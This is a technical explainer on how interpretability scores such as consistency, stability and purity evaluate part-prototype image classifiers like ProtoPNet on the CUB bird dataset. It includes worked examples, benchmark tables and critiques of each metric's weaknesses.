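# Measuring the quality of prototype explanations in image classifiers

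## What part-prototype networks claim and what can be tested

A part-prototype network is an image classifier that scores each class by how closely regions of an image match a set of learned prototypes. A prototype is a vector meant to represent one recognisable part, such as the head of a particular species of sparrow. Users see it as a patch from a training photograph. For a new image, the network can show which region matched which patch, and the user reads the pairing as "this looks like that". The network also uses these matches to compute the classification, whereas post-hoc methods produce a separate explanation for a classifier that has already been trained.

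*This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li et al., 2018) introduced ProtoPNet, the first of these networks, and most later designs keep its basic structure. ProtoTree arranges the prototypes in a decision tree, ProtoPool lets several classes share them, and PIP-Net can return no prediction when nothing in the image matches well. *This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski et al., 2025) surveyed 53 papers on these networks and still listed the lack of standard evaluation as an open problem. Several groups have proposed scores for the quality of the explanations, and what each score can detect depends on how ProtoPNet computes a class from pixels.

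### From image to class score

ProtoPNet begins with an ordinary convolutional network that has already learned general visual features from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. This backbone takes an image of 224 by 224 pixels and outputs a grid of 7 by 7 cells, each holding a vector of 128, 256 or 512 numbers. Every prototype is a vector of the same length. The network measures the squared distance d² between a prototype and each cell, then converts it into a similarity:

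similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

The small constant ε keeps the value finite when the distance is zero. The value is large for a close match and near zero for a distant one. The 49 values for one prototype form its similarity map. ProtoPNet keeps only the highest value in the map as the prototype's score, so a prototype counts as present if it matches well anywhere in the image. For each class, a final layer multiplies each prototype's score by a weight and adds up the results.

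Chen and colleagues assigned ten prototypes to each of 200 bird species. The weight from a prototype to its own species starts at 1, and its weight to every other species starts at −0.5. A later training stage pushes the −0.5 weights towards zero to discourage the network from reasoning mainly by exclusion (it is not a warbler, so it must be a sparrow).

A toy example with three prototypes and a four-cell grid shows the arithmetic. Two prototypes belong to the clay-coloured sparrow and one to the similar Brewer's sparrow. The distances are invented, and ε is 0.0001. The squared distance between the clay-coloured sparrow's head prototype and the upper-right cell is 0.02, so their similarity is log(1.02 / 0.0201), or 3.93. The other similarities in the table are calculated the same way.

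| Prototype | Upper left | Upper right | Lower left | Lower right | Score kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clay-coloured sparrow, head | 1.10 | 3.93 | 0.69 | 0.41 | 3.93 |
| Clay-coloured sparrow, wing | 0.69 | 0.41 | 3.04 | 1.10 | 3.04 |
| Brewer's sparrow, head | 0.41 | 1.47 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.47 |

If the weights to other species have reached zero, the clay-coloured sparrow totals 3.93 + 3.04 = 6.97 and Brewer's sparrow totals 1.47. Softmax, the usual conversion to probabilities, then gives the clay-coloured sparrow 99.6%. Under the starting weights, the totals would be 6.24 and −2.02. The head scores are close to those Chen and colleagues reported for a real photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow, which were 3.954 for its own species' head prototype and 1.447 for the Brewer's.

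Training pulls at least one cell of each image towards a prototype of the right species and pushes all of the image's cells away from the prototypes of other species. A step called projection then replaces each prototype with the nearest cell vector from a training image of its own species. The prototype can then be shown as a picture, because its vector comes from a specific place in a specific photograph. Across six backbones, ProtoPNet's accuracy ranged from 3.5 percentage points below to 2.9 points above that of the same backbone without prototypes.

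### How the marked region reaches the user

A similarity map of 49 numbers is hard for a birdwatcher to interpret, so ProtoPNet enlarges it to the size of the image, smoothing between cells, and overlays it on the photograph as a heatmap. The marked region is the smallest rectangle that encloses every pixel whose enlarged value is in the top 5%. On a 224 by 224 image, the top 5% is about 2,500 pixels. The rectangle is roughly 50 by 50 if those pixels sit together and larger if they are spread out. ProtoPNet uses the same procedure to cut the prototype's patch out of its training photograph, so both regions in the "this looks like that" comparison depend on the enlargement.

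The enlargement assumes that the upper-right cell of the grid describes the upper-right corner of the picture, but nothing in the architecture ensures this. Each layer of a convolutional network mixes information from neighbouring positions, so a cell in the last layer can contain information from pixels far from its own square. *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks* (Huang, Xue and colleagues, 2022) identifies this untested assumption as a weakness of the whole family of networks. Some researchers have replaced the enlargement with Prototypical Relevance Propagation, which traces a similarity score back through the layers to the pixels.

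### Five claims inside one phrase

A user who relies on the explanation "this looks like that" accepts at least five claims, and a network can satisfy some of them and fail others.

One claim is that a prototype marks the same part in every image. If its patch shows a head, the prototype should mark heads in other photographs of the species. The consistency score and purity both test this by collecting the marked regions from many images and checking which human-labelled parts fall inside them.

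The match should also survive small changes to the image. A user who sees a prototype on the wing would be surprised to find it on the tail after noise too faint to notice is added. Tests of this, such as the stability score, perturb the image and compare the marked regions or the similarities before and after. *The Co-12 Recipe for Evaluating Interpretable Part-Prototype Image Classifiers* (Nauta and Seifert, 2023) reports that ProtoPNet's similarity scores dropped drastically when Hoffmann and colleagues compressed images or added noise that people cannot see.

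Another claim is that the marked region is the one the network used. Part labels cannot test this, because a box may lie on a head while the high similarity comes from pixels elsewhere, and a count of labels would still record a success. A locality test checks the claim directly by changing pixels outside the box and measuring whether the match changes. The previous two claims also depend on this one, since any error in drawing the region carries over into a consistency or stability score computed from it.

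The reported importance of a part should match its effect on the decision. In the toy case, the head prototype contributes 3.93 of the clay-coloured sparrow's 6.97 points, but hiding the head would lower the score by only 2.83, rather than the 3.93 a user would naturally expect. With the upper-right cell gone, the prototype uses its next-best match, which contributes 1.10 in the upper left. This assumes that the other cells stay the same, which they may not in a real network. Huang and colleagues found a worse problem in ProtoPNet's last training stage, which can make the weight between a prototype and its own species negative, so that a strong match lowers that species' score.

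Testing a part's importance means removing it and measuring how the network's output changes. This is difficult with photographs, because a bird whose head is covered by a grey rectangle looks like nothing in the training set, and the network may react to the rectangle. Nauta and Seifert add that a part can occur more than once, so if one tyre of a car is masked, a tyre prototype matches another. FunnyBirds, a benchmark of computer-generated birds, avoids the masking problem by rendering the same bird without the part.

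Finally, people have to be able to see the similarity. Two patches whose vectors are close together may not look alike to a person, or may not be alike in the way the person expects. A prototype may respond to colour where the user sees shape, and the box around the patch does not show which. Elhadri and colleagues reproduce a ProtoTree example in which pairs of patches have similarity scores from 0.960 to 0.993, though a person may find them quite different. Only studies with human participants directly test whether people see the similarity.

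*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes whether an explanation matches human expectations from whether it is faithful to the network, which are easy to confuse. A faithful explanation of a classifier that has learned nonsense from flawed data will look strange, and a reasonable-looking explanation may have little to do with the network's calculation. For example, a prototype that marks the sky behind gulls would fail a comparison with bird parts, but it might accurately show what the network relies on.

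### Evidence by selected pictures

For several years, the main evidence for these claims was a small set of selected images. Chen and colleagues said they did not measure whether prototypes stand for recognisable concepts because doing so required fine-grained labels, and the labelled collection others had used did not suit bird species. They showed examples instead. One figure shows the training and test patches nearest to three prototypes, which depict the heads of black-footed albatrosses, the yellow wing stripes of golden-winged warblers, and the feet of a gull. They added that a prototype's nearest patches generally share one meaning, and that the exceptions are usually background patches, which they could prune automatically. That may be right, but the figure covers only three of 2,000 prototypes, and readers cannot tell how typical they are.

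Papers in the wider field also relied on examples of this kind. Nauta and colleagues examined 312 papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduced a method for explaining machine-learning models. One in three offered only such examples as evidence, and only one in five ran an evaluation with users. Huang and colleagues complained that papers on part-prototype networks had demonstrated interpretability with "only a few visualization examples", and proposed their consistency and stability scores in response.

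### The bird dataset behind most of the scores

Replacing pictures with counts requires images in which someone has marked where the parts are. *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset* (Wah, Branson and colleagues, 2011) provides these for birds. The dataset, usually called CUB-200-2011 or CUB, holds 11,788 photographs of 200 species, around 60 for most species. In each photograph, five crowd workers clicked on the position of 15 named parts or recorded that a part was out of sight. The dataset stores the median position of each part, called a keypoint. It also includes a box around the bird in each image, labels for 312 visual attributes such as belly colour, and object masks that separate the bird's pixels from the background.

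Chen and colleagues chose CUB for their first case study, and it has remained the usual benchmark. Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, attribute its value to its rich annotations, which let a program check individual parts. All 200 species share the same 15 parts, so one rule can grade every prototype in a network without new human labour. ProtoPNet is trained without the part keypoints, so they provide a reasonably independent check. Stanford Cars, the other common test bed, has 16,185 images of 196 car models but no comparable part labels.

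Relying on one dataset has drawbacks. A keypoint is a single position, so a marked region can cover most of a wing and still count as a failure if it misses the wing's keypoint. Nauta and Seifert note that a prototype may be meaningful even if it represents a colour, texture or shape that has no label. Wah and colleagues themselves warned that part locations are more prone to error and disagreement than species labels. The samples are also small. TensorFlow's dataset catalogue lists 5,794 test images, about 29 per species, so a single photograph changes a per-species percentage by more than three points.

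Caltech also warns on the dataset's page that some of the images appear in ImageNet. ProtoPNet's backbones are pretrained on ImageNet, so their training data may include a few of the test images. This overlap probably affects accuracy more than the interpretability scores, but it may affect those too.

### The Co-12 list and the gaps it exposed

Nauta and colleagues proposed a broader checklist, the Co-12 properties, and Nauta and Seifert then applied it to part-prototype networks. Six properties concern the content of an explanation: correctness (whether it is faithful to the model), completeness (how much of the model's behaviour it covers), consistency (whether identical inputs receive identical explanations, including after retraining from a different random start), continuity (whether similar inputs get similar explanations), contrastivity (whether it distinguishes one outcome from another)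 and covariate complexity (whether people can understand the features it uses). Compactness, composition and confidence describe its presentation. Context, coherence and controllability concern whether it meets the user's needs, fits their prior knowledge and allows them to intervene. Other papers use some of these terms differently. The consistency score of Huang and colleagues measures whether a prototype keeps to one part, which would fall under covariate complexity in the Co-12 list, while their stability score would fall under continuity.

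Nauta and Seifert hold that part-prototype networks satisfy correctness by design, because the explanation and the classifier are the same calculation, and that only the drawing of prototypes as image patches remains to be checked. Correctness by design does hold for the arithmetic from prototype scores to class totals. But the drawing matters more than this suggests, since it is all that most users see, and the claims about the marked region and about a part's importance both depend on it. To test the drawing, Nauta and Seifert recommend synthetic images whose decisive features are known in advance, and deletion tests adapted to parts that occur more than once.

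They also found that researchers had barely measured how far the explanations change between training runs, whether different prototypes land on different places in the same image, or how reliable the networks' confidence is on unfamiliar inputs. Researchers still commonly used example pictures to show that prototypes fit human knowledge. The largest study of usefulness they could cite recruited lay crowd workers, about 50 per experiment, and left tests with domain experts doing their own work for future research.

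## The consistency and stability scores

Huang and colleagues proposed two scores, both based on which annotated bird parts lie near the point where a prototype best matches an image. The consistency score compares these parts across photographs of one species, while the stability score compares them for a single photograph with and without added noise.

### From a similarity map to a row of parts

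Huang and colleagues enlarge the similarity map as ProtoPNet does, then centre a box of 72 by 72 pixels on its highest pixel. The box is the same size for every prototype, image and network, and on a 224 by 224 image it covers 5,184 of 50,176 pixels, or 10.3%. ProtoPNet instead draws a rectangle around the top 5% of pixels in the map, so the region Huang and colleagues grade is not exactly the one a ProtoPNet user sees, although both contain the map's highest point.

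The contents of the box become a row of 15 entries, one for each of CUB's named parts. An entry is 1 if that part's keypoint lies inside the box and 0 otherwise. A box over a sparrow's face might produce ones for the beak, forehead, crown and right eye, and zeros for the other eleven parts. A part hidden from the camera always gets a 0 because it has no keypoint.

### Consistency across photographs

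Each prototype belongs to one species, and the consistency score uses all the test images of that species. Averaging the rows over those images gives 15 shares, one per part, each saying how often the box held that part. A prototype counts as consistent if its largest share reaches a threshold, which Huang and colleagues set at 0.8. The score is the percentage of consistent prototypes among all M prototypes in the network:

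aⱼ = average of oⱼ(x) over the test images x of prototype j's species

consistency = (1/M) Σⱼ 1[ max(aⱼ) ≥ 0.8 ]

Here oⱼ(x) is the row of zeros and ones for prototype j on image x, and 1[ ] equals 1 when the condition inside the brackets holds and 0 otherwise.

For example, a prototype's species might have 30 test images, with the box containing the beak in 18, a wing in 9 and no keypoint in 3. The shares are 18/30 = 0.6 for the beak, 9/30 = 0.3 for the wing and 0 for everything else. The largest share is below 0.8, so the prototype counts as inconsistent and adds nothing to the network's consistency score. It would have needed the beak in 24 images to count as consistent.

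Huang and colleagues illustrate the two outcomes with two real prototypes for the yellow-billed cuckoo. One repeatedly lands on the head and has a best share of 0.97. The other moves between the wing, the belly and the feet. Its best share is 0.33 in a caption of the paper but 0.13 in the text, and both figures are below the threshold.

### Stability under noise

For the stability score, the same procedure runs twice on each test image, once on the original and once on a copy with noise ξ added. An image counts as a success if the two rows are identical:

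stability = (1/M) Σⱼ ( share of test images x with oⱼ(x) = oⱼ(x + ξ) )

The stability score has no threshold, so a prototype whose row stays the same under noise in 77% of images contributes 0.77. The main benchmark adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to each input value. If the inputs have already been normalised to a standard deviation of 1, as is common for these networks, the noise is a fifth as large as the ordinary variation between pixels.

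Suppose noise moves the toy prototype's box in some images. The beak stays in the box in 15 of its 18 images, the wing stays in 5 of its 9, and the 3 boxes that contained no part still contain none. The prototype's stability is (15 + 5 + 3)/30, or 0.77. The three boxes without a part count as successes, so a prototype that responds to the background can still score as stable.

All 15 entries must match, so if a box on the head shifts far enough to lose the nape, the image counts as a failure even though the box is still on the head. The typical shift depends on the backbone. Neighbouring cells of a 7 by 7 grid are 32 pixels apart on a 224-pixel image, so when noise moves the winning cell to a neighbouring one, the box shifts by almost half its width. In a vision transformer that divides the image into 14-pixel squares, the smallest shift is 14 pixels, which is less likely to change any of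 the entries.

Huang and colleagues also define an adversarial variant, which replaces the random noise with projected gradient descent. This standard attack adjusts the pixels step by step, within a small limit, to disturb the prototype's similarity map as much as possible. In principle, this variant is the harsher test, because the attack searches for the change that moves the box. They report that this and other variants gave results in line with those for random noise.

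### The benchmark in 2023

Huang and colleagues applied both scores to five existing networks on CUB, using five convolutional backbones pretrained on ImageNet. Besides ProtoPNet, ProtoTree and ProtoPool, they included TesNet, which gives each class its own subspace of the feature space, and Deformable ProtoPNet, whose prototypes are made of pieces that can shift relative to one another to follow a bird's pose. The table gives consistency followed by stability for each backbone, both in percent. It also gives the range of accuracy across the five backbones.

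| Network | ResNet34 | ResNet152 | VGG19 | DenseNet121 | DenseNet161 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree | 10.0 / 21.6 | 16.4 / 23.2 | 17.6 / 19.8 | 21.5 / 24.4 | 18.8 / 28.9 | 68.7–73.2 |
| ProtoPNet | 15.1 / 53.8 | 28.3 / 56.7 | 31.6 / 60.4 | 24.9 / 58.9 | 21.2 / 58.2 | 78.0–80.2 |
| ProtoPool | 32.4 / 57.6 | 35.7 / 58.4 | 36.2 / 62.7 | 48.5 / 55.3 | 40.6 / 61.2 | 78.4–82.0 |
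| Deformable ProtoPNet | 39.9 / 57.0 | 44.2 / 53.5 | 40.6 / 61.5 | 61.4 / 64.7 | 46.7 / 63.9 | 77.9–83.3 |
| TesNet | 53.3 / 65.4 | 48.6 / 60.0 | 46.8 / 58.2 | 63.1 / 66.1 | 62.2 / 67.5 | 81.4–84.8 |
| Huang and colleagues' network | 70.6 / 72.1 | 62.1 / 70.8 | 56.5 / 63.5 | 68.1 / 67.6 | 72.0 / 71.8 | 82.5–86.5 |

ProtoPNet scored between 15.1 and 31.6 for consistency, so on every backbone more than two thirds of its prototypes did not stay on one object part. This was a serious result because other researchers were already adapting the design for image segmentation and reinforcement learning. TesNet scored between 46.8 and 63.1. Stability scores differed much less between networks. Every network except ProtoTree scored between 53.5 and 72.1, while the contents of ProtoTree's boxes changed in more than 70% of cases.

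Huang and colleagues got the best results, with consistency scores of 56.5 to 72.0, from a network they built themselves. They started from ProtoPNet, replaced its distance-based similarity with an inner product, added a penalty that pushes the prototypes of one species apart, and changed some training settings. On ResNet34, these changes alone raised consistency from 15.1 to 52.9.

They then added two modules. The first removes every connection between a prototype and the species it does not belong to. In ProtoPNet, a chipping sparrow prototype that matches the wing must also avoid matching the almost identical wing of a field sparrow, and this conflict can stop it from matching the wing at all. Removing the connections raised consistency on ResNet34 to 67.5. The second module addresses the doubtful assumption that a cell in the last layer describes the matching square of the image. During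 training, it penalises the network when the pattern of similarities between positions in a deep layer differs from the pattern in a shallow layer, where each cell still depends on a small patch. This added another 3.1 points.

The revised similarity, the penalty and the settings produced about two thirds of the total gain on ResNet34, before either module was added. An older network's low consistency score may partly reflect how it was trained.

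### Does accuracy go with consistency?

Huang and colleagues conclude that accuracy is positively correlated with both scores, which would mean that researchers need not sacrifice accuracy for consistency or stability. For a given backbone, the more accurate network in their benchmark generally has the higher scores. In ProtoPNet, on three backbones, species with a larger share of consistent prototypes have higher average accuracy. The consistency score also rises as ProtoPNet trains. Their explanation for the correlation is that a network that compares the head in a test image with the stomach in a training image will often choose the wrong species.

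That is plausible, but other things could produce the same pattern. The networks in the benchmark differ in several respects, and a better feature space could improve both classification and localisation without one causing the other. In the comparison between species, both numbers come from the same 29 or so photographs. A bird with a distinctive head, photographed clearly from the side, is both easier to classify and an easier target for the box. Almost any useful property of a network improves from the early epochs, so two such properties will rise together in the training curves whether or not they are connected.

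In the benchmark, ProtoPNet's accuracy and consistency tend to move in opposite directions when only the backbone varies. Its consistency is highest with VGG19 (31.6), where its accuracy ties for lowest (78.0%). Its consistency is lowest with ResNet34, where its accuracy is 79.2%. Five backbones are too few to establish a negative relationship, but they show that the positive relationship between accuracy and consistency depends on what varies.

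A cleaner test would hold accuracy fixed and see whether consistency can still change. Tan, Zhou and Chen (2024) did something close to this in *Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks*. They took an ordinary trained classifier and split the weight vector for each species into a few prototypes that add up exactly to the original vector. Their first approximation left a remainder, which they had to divide among the prototypes. They compared dividing it in fixed proportions with an optimised division that keeps each prototype's similarity map close to its original shape. The predictions should be identical either way, because the prototypes add up to the same vector, but the optimised division scored far higher on both consistency and stability.

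In *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning*, Zhu, Fan and colleagues (2025) retrained several older designs on DINOv2, a vision transformer that had learned general features without labels. With three prototypes per species, ProtoPNet reached 88.5% accuracy on CUB, higher than any network in the table above, but its consistency score was 0.77%, or about five consistent prototypes out of 600.

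Zhu and colleagues also built their own network, which finds prototypes by clustering the features of each species. With the backbone frozen, it reached 78.0% accuracy and a consistency score of 63.7. Fine-tuning without the loss that ties features to their assigned prototypes raised accuracy to 90.8% but lowered consistency to 55.6. The full version, which includes that loss, reached 91.0% and 66.4. The two goals are therefore compatible, but improving accuracy did not by itself improve consistency.

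Carretero, Angulo and colleagues (2026), in *OPAL*, report a similar separation. Their network assigns each species a set of fixed, mutually perpendicular directions as its prototypes and trains the backbone to align image features with them. Prototypes compete for each position in the image, and each takes its evidence only from its strongest position. Removing both mechanisms lowered accuracy by 0.6 points, consistency by 10.2 and stability by 10.8.

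These results suggest that a design that matches parts more reliably may also classify better, but that accuracy cannot replace the consistency or stability score. The difference between accuracy and these scores is likely to matter more as backbones improve, since a strong backbone can classify birds well with prototypes that don't mark any particular part.

### The threshold, the labels and the box

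Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2023) used both scores to evaluate their part-prototype network, PixPNet, in *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks*, and listed the scores' weaknesses. They call the 0.8 threshold arbitrary. A network whose prototypes all have a best share of 0.79 scores 0, while one whose prototypes all have 0.81 scores 100, although a user could hardly tell them apart. This is worse with small test sets, because one image can decide whether a prototype passes. With 29 test images, 23 hits give a share of 0.793 and 24 give 0.828.

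They would prefer a soft score, the average of the best shares with no threshold. The toy prototype would then contribute 0.6 instead of nothing. Most of the soft scores they computed fell between 0.6 and 0.8, just below the pass mark. If individual prototypes cluster there too, a small improvement in a network could produce a large jump in its published consistency score. But a soft score of 0.7 could describe either a network of uniformly mediocre prototypes or a mixture of excellent and useless ones. Publishing the distribution of best shares would show which it was.

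The labels cause a different problem, because CUB has separate keypoints for the left and right eye, leg and wing. Suppose a prototype marks the near wing in all 30 test images, 16 of which show the bird's left side and 14 its right. If no other keypoint lies in the box, the shares are 0.53 for the left wing and 0.47 for the right, so the prototype counts as inconsistent even though it marks the wing every time. This affects prototypes on the head less, because the beak, crown, forehead, nape and throat have no left and right versions.

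Carmichael and colleagues therefore merge left and right. They point out that training images are often flipped at random, which makes the distinction meaningless to the network. They also stop counting an image against a prototype when the part is not visible in it.

Both corrections are sensible, but they can only raise a network's scores, and Carmichael and colleagues compared PixPNet's corrected results with uncorrected figures copied from Huang and colleagues. PixPNet's best consistency, 69.5 on a VGG16 backbone, is therefore not comparable with TesNet's 63.1. Carmichael and colleagues also left their photographs uncropped, although photographs for these networks are usually cropped to the bird. An uncropped bird takes up less of the image, so a 72-pixel box covers more of the bird.

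A deeper objection to the box is that its size is the same for every architecture, although the area that a cell depends on varies widely. In most of the backbones that earlier papers used, every cell of the last layer can depend on the whole image, while in the most constrained version of PixPNet it depends on about 10% of the pixels on average. A fixed box makes both kinds of network look equally precise.

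Its position is also open to question, because it relies on enlarging the similarity map. Carmichael and colleagues replaced the enlargement with a mapping based on the pixels that can affect each cell, and scored the same trained networks both ways. On VGG16, consistency was 69.5 with their mapping and 44.1 with the enlargement. On ResNet50, the enlargement scored higher, at 53.5 compared with 47.9 for their mapping. A published score therefore depends on both the network and the mapping method, and changing the method alone can move the score by about 25 points.

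### Background prototypes and crowded heads

If a prototype always matches the sky, its box never holds a keypoint, so its row is all zeros in every image. Its best share is 0 and it fails the consistency test, which is reasonable for something presented as a bird part. But its stability is 100%, because adding noise leaves the row at all zeros as long as the box stays off the bird, even if the box moves from one corner of the sky to the other.

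Carmichael and colleagues note that prototypes learn backgrounds and other objects that help separate classes, such as oceans, tree branches and human hands. They add that such a prototype can pass the consistency test, because a box of this size may include a nearby bird part. A branch prototype is likely to pass this way, since the feet gripping the branch are usually within 36 pixels.

The results on DINOv2 seem to show this problem. With five prototypes per species, ProtoPNet had a consistency of 1.3 and a stability of 63.8, which is higher than its stability on any backbone in the 2023 benchmark. In the two example images that Zhu and colleagues show, its strongest responses lie mostly outside the bird, scattered over the background. Deformable ProtoPNet scored 2.8 and 80.4. An early variant of Zhu and colleagues' own method, which lacked the constraints that keep the clusters distinct,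 classified only 9.25% of the images correctly and still had a stability of 75.5. Low consistency with high stability does not prove that the boxes lie off the bird, since a prototype could move between parts from one photograph to the next and still be stable under noise. But a stability score is not very informative without the consistency score. A simple fix would be to leave out images in which both rows are empty, or to report their number separately.

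Crowded keypoints cause the opposite distortion, making some prototypes look more precise than they are. Seven of CUB's 15 keypoints are on or next to the head: the beak, crown, forehead, nape, throat and two eyes. The other eight, on the belly, breast, back, tail, wings and legs, are spread over a much larger area. Suppose the head spans 50 pixels of a 224-pixel image. The box reaches 36 pixels in each direction from its centre, so any keypoint within 11 pixels of the middle of the head is inside the box wherever on the head the peak falls. Passing the test on the head therefore shows only that the box stays around the head. A prototype could match the beak in one photograph and the nape in the next and still count as perfectly consistent, because the forehead, say, was in the box both times.

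The same crowding makes stability harder to achieve for head prototypes, since a small shift can drop one of several keypoints and change the row. Crowding therefore affects the two scores in opposite ways, for reasons unrelated to how understandable the prototypes are.

### What chance alone would give

Neither formula corrects for chance. If a useless prototype's box lands at a random place in each image, it contains a given keypoint about 10% of the time, or less if the keypoint is near the edge. The probability that it contains the same keypoint in at least 24 of 29 images is then below one in a billion billion.

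If we assume, more generously, that the box always lands somewhere on the bird and that the bird fills half of the cropped image, the figure for one keypoint rises to at most about 21%. The probability of passing is still below one in a hundred billion. Random placement therefore gives a consistency score of zero, so even ProtoPNet's 15.1 is evidence of some regularity. The more informative baseline is a prototype that finds the head of any bird and nothing more specific, which would pass every time given the geometry above.

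Random boxes would score much higher on stability than on consistency. Suppose that half of all random boxes hold no keypoint, though the true share depends on how tightly the images are cropped. Two independent random boxes on the same image would both be empty a quarter of the time, and occasionally they would hold the same parts, so a network with random boxes would score at least 25%. ProtoTree's stability scores of 19.8% to 28.9% could be close to the score of random boxes. A prototype that ignored the image, with a map that always peaked in the same corner, would score 100%.

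*FaCT* (2025) proposes the C² score, which corrects for chance. The method takes the image regions where a learned concept is active, describes them with DINOv2 features, measures how similar these features are across images, and subtracts the value for a random baseline. *FaCT* avoids human labels mainly because tests based on annotated parts cover only a small set of classes and assume that every concept corresponds to an annotated part. The C² score applies to any dataset and can give a high score to a concept, such as a colour pattern, that has no keypoint. However, it doesn't name parts, and it depends on DINOv2 to determine which regions look alike. It would therefore be poorly suited to evaluating a network like Zhu and colleagues', which uses DINOv2 as its backbone.

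### Things the scores leave out

A network could have ten prototypes per species, all on the head, and reach a consistency of 100, although its explanations would repeat one observation ten times. To detect this, Zhu and colleagues introduced a distinctiveness score, which is 100% minus the average overlap between the boxes of a species' prototypes. With three prototypes per species on DINOv2, the network of Huang and colleagues had a consistency of 67.8 and a distinctiveness of only 25.7. Zhu and colleagues' network had a consistency of 61.2 and a distinctiveness of 86.4, so a user would learn about more of the bird from it despite its lower consistency.

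The consistency and stability scores compare boxes on test images with one another. They don't use the training patch that a user sees on the "that" side of the comparison. Carmichael and colleagues point out that Huang and colleagues' network omits the projection step, so a user can still look at the training patches nearest to a prototype, but none of them is the prototype itself. "This looks like that" is therefore a less literal description of this network, which had the highest consistency in the 2023 benchmark, and neither score measures this difference.

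The formulas assign each prototype to a single species, but designs such as ProtoPool share prototypes between species. IVPT, introduced in *Exploring Interpretability for Visual Prompt Tuning with Cross-layer Concepts* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), learns one set of concepts for all categories. To score a shared prototype, someone has to choose which species' test images to include, and the choice affects the result. The test is harder for a head prototype shared by 20 species if the images of all 20 are pooled than if each species is scored separately.

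### Values published since the benchmark

The scores are still used despite these objections, largely because they take little computation and allow comparison with earlier papers. The next table gives later results on CUB under the original definitions, with Huang and colleagues' best consistency score for reference. Where a paper tested several backbones or settings, the table shows one of its strongest results.

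| Network and source | Backbone | Consistency | Stability | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues' network | DenseNet161 | 72.0 | 71.8 | 86.5 |
| Post-hoc prototypes, Tan and colleagues | DenseNet121 | 65.2 | 82.8 | 84.1 |
| Clustered prototypes, Zhu and colleagues | DINOv2 ViT-B/14 | 66.4 | 83.0 | 90.8 |
| LucidPPN, in Carretero and colleagues | not listed | 71.2 | 66.3 | 81.5 |
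| PIP-Net, in Carretero and colleagues | not listed | 49.8 | 89.7 | 84.3 |
| OPAL, Carretero and colleagues | ConvNeXt-Tiny | 50.5 | 75.9 | 85.6 |

The 2023 network still has the highest consistency score, 72.0 on DenseNet161. (Carmichael and colleagues quote 73.2 for it, from a 2022 preprint.) PIP-Net has the highest stability score, 89.7. Zhu and colleagues' clustered prototypes come closest to combining the two, with 66.4 for consistency and 83.0 for stability on a DINOv2 backbone. OPAL, the newest entry, is well behind on consistency. Progress since 2023 has been in accuracy and stability, and some of the accuracy gain comes from stronger backbones.

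LucidPPN separates colour from shape and, according to Carretero and colleagues, aligns its prototypes during training with part masks from another model, PDiscoNet. This explains its result, because training on part regions gives a network an advantage on a test about parts, although LucidPPN does not use CUB's keypoints. Its accuracy is 81.5%, below that of most of the networks it beats on consistency, which is another exception to the link that Huang and colleagues proposed.

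Carretero and colleagues rank OPAL second on both scores, behind LucidPPN on consistency and PIP-Net on stability. But their comparison, which takes its figures for ProtoPNet, ProtoTree and ProtoPool from Huang and colleagues' ResNet152 results, omits Huang and colleagues' own network, which scored 62.1 on consistency and 70.8 on stability with the same backbone. It also omits the post-hoc prototypes of Tan and colleagues, which scored 60.0 and 76.0 on ResNet152, higher than OPAL on consistency and 0.1 points higher on stability.

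Tan and colleagues made a similar choice in 2024. They compared their post-hoc prototypes with the basic version of Huang and colleagues' network, without its two modules, and described this as the fair comparison. Against the full version, their prototypes have lower consistency on all five backbones but higher stability on four.

The scores also depend on the number of prototypes, which many tables do not show. Tan and colleagues used three per species and Huang and colleagues used ten. When Zhu and colleagues trained TesNet on DINOv2, its consistency was 36.3 with three prototypes per species and 58.6 with five, while its accuracy barely changed. That difference in consistency is larger than most of the gaps between competing networks.

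## Purity and overlap with annotated regions

Purity measures how many of the ten images that best match a prototype show the same part. The consistency score instead uses every test image of the prototype's species, including images where the prototype matches nothing well. *PIP-Net* (Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues, 2023) introduced purity, and other groups have since adapted it. Other scores measure how much of the marked region lies on the bird or inside an outline that an expert drew.

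### The ten best patches

Nauta and colleagues start from the assumption that a prototype people can understand should correspond to one object part, such as an eye or a wing. For each prototype, they select the ten images with the highest similarity scores and take the best-matching patch of 32 by 32 pixels from each. On a 224 by 224 image, this patch is the size of one cell of ProtoPNet's 7 by 7 grid. It covers 2% of the image, about a fifth of the area of the box in the consistency score. They then count the patches that contain each part's keypoint:

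purity = maxₖ ( nₖ / 10 )

Here nₖ is the number of patches that contain the keypoint of part k. A network's purity is the average purity of all prototypes that have a non-zero weight for at least one species. Nauta and colleagues calculate it once with the ten best training images and once with the ten best test images.

According to the *Supplementary material for PIP-Net* (Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues, 2023), where CUB has separate left and right keypoints for a part, purity uses whichever is nearer to the patch. This reduces the 15 parts to 12, so a prototype that always marks the near wing counts as pure.

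Purity is also stricter than the consistency score on the head because its patch is smaller. The patch reaches only 16 pixels from its centre, so no keypoint stays inside it at every position on the head.

### What ten images hide

The toy prototype from the previous section failed the consistency test because its box contained the beak in only 18 of 30 test images. Suppose its ten best matches all come from those 18 images, and the smaller patch also contains the beak's keypoint each time. Its purity is then 1.0. If three of the ten were wings instead, its purity would be 0.7.

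Both scores describe the prototype correctly, but a user could easily misread the purity of 1.0. The prototype's ten strongest matches are all beaks, but the model also takes its best match in each of the other 20 images, wherever that is, and adds the score to the species' total. A birdwatcher could not tell from the purity that the prototype might also mark a wing at moderate similarity. The ten images are an even smaller share of the relevant images when many species share a prototype. They make up a third of one species' test images but only 0.17% of CUB's whole test set.

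Nauta and colleagues use clip-art pictures of two children, who are happy if there is a sun or a dog, to illustrate the problem they wanted to solve. ProtoPNet and similar networks pull images of one class towards the same prototypes, so they can learn a single prototype for both objects, which would baffle a user. If the prototype's ten best matches were five suns and five dogs, its purity would be 0.5, and the mixture would be detectable. But if the network matched dogs slightly more strongly than suns, all ten could be dogs, and the purity would be 1.0 even though the prototype also matched suns.

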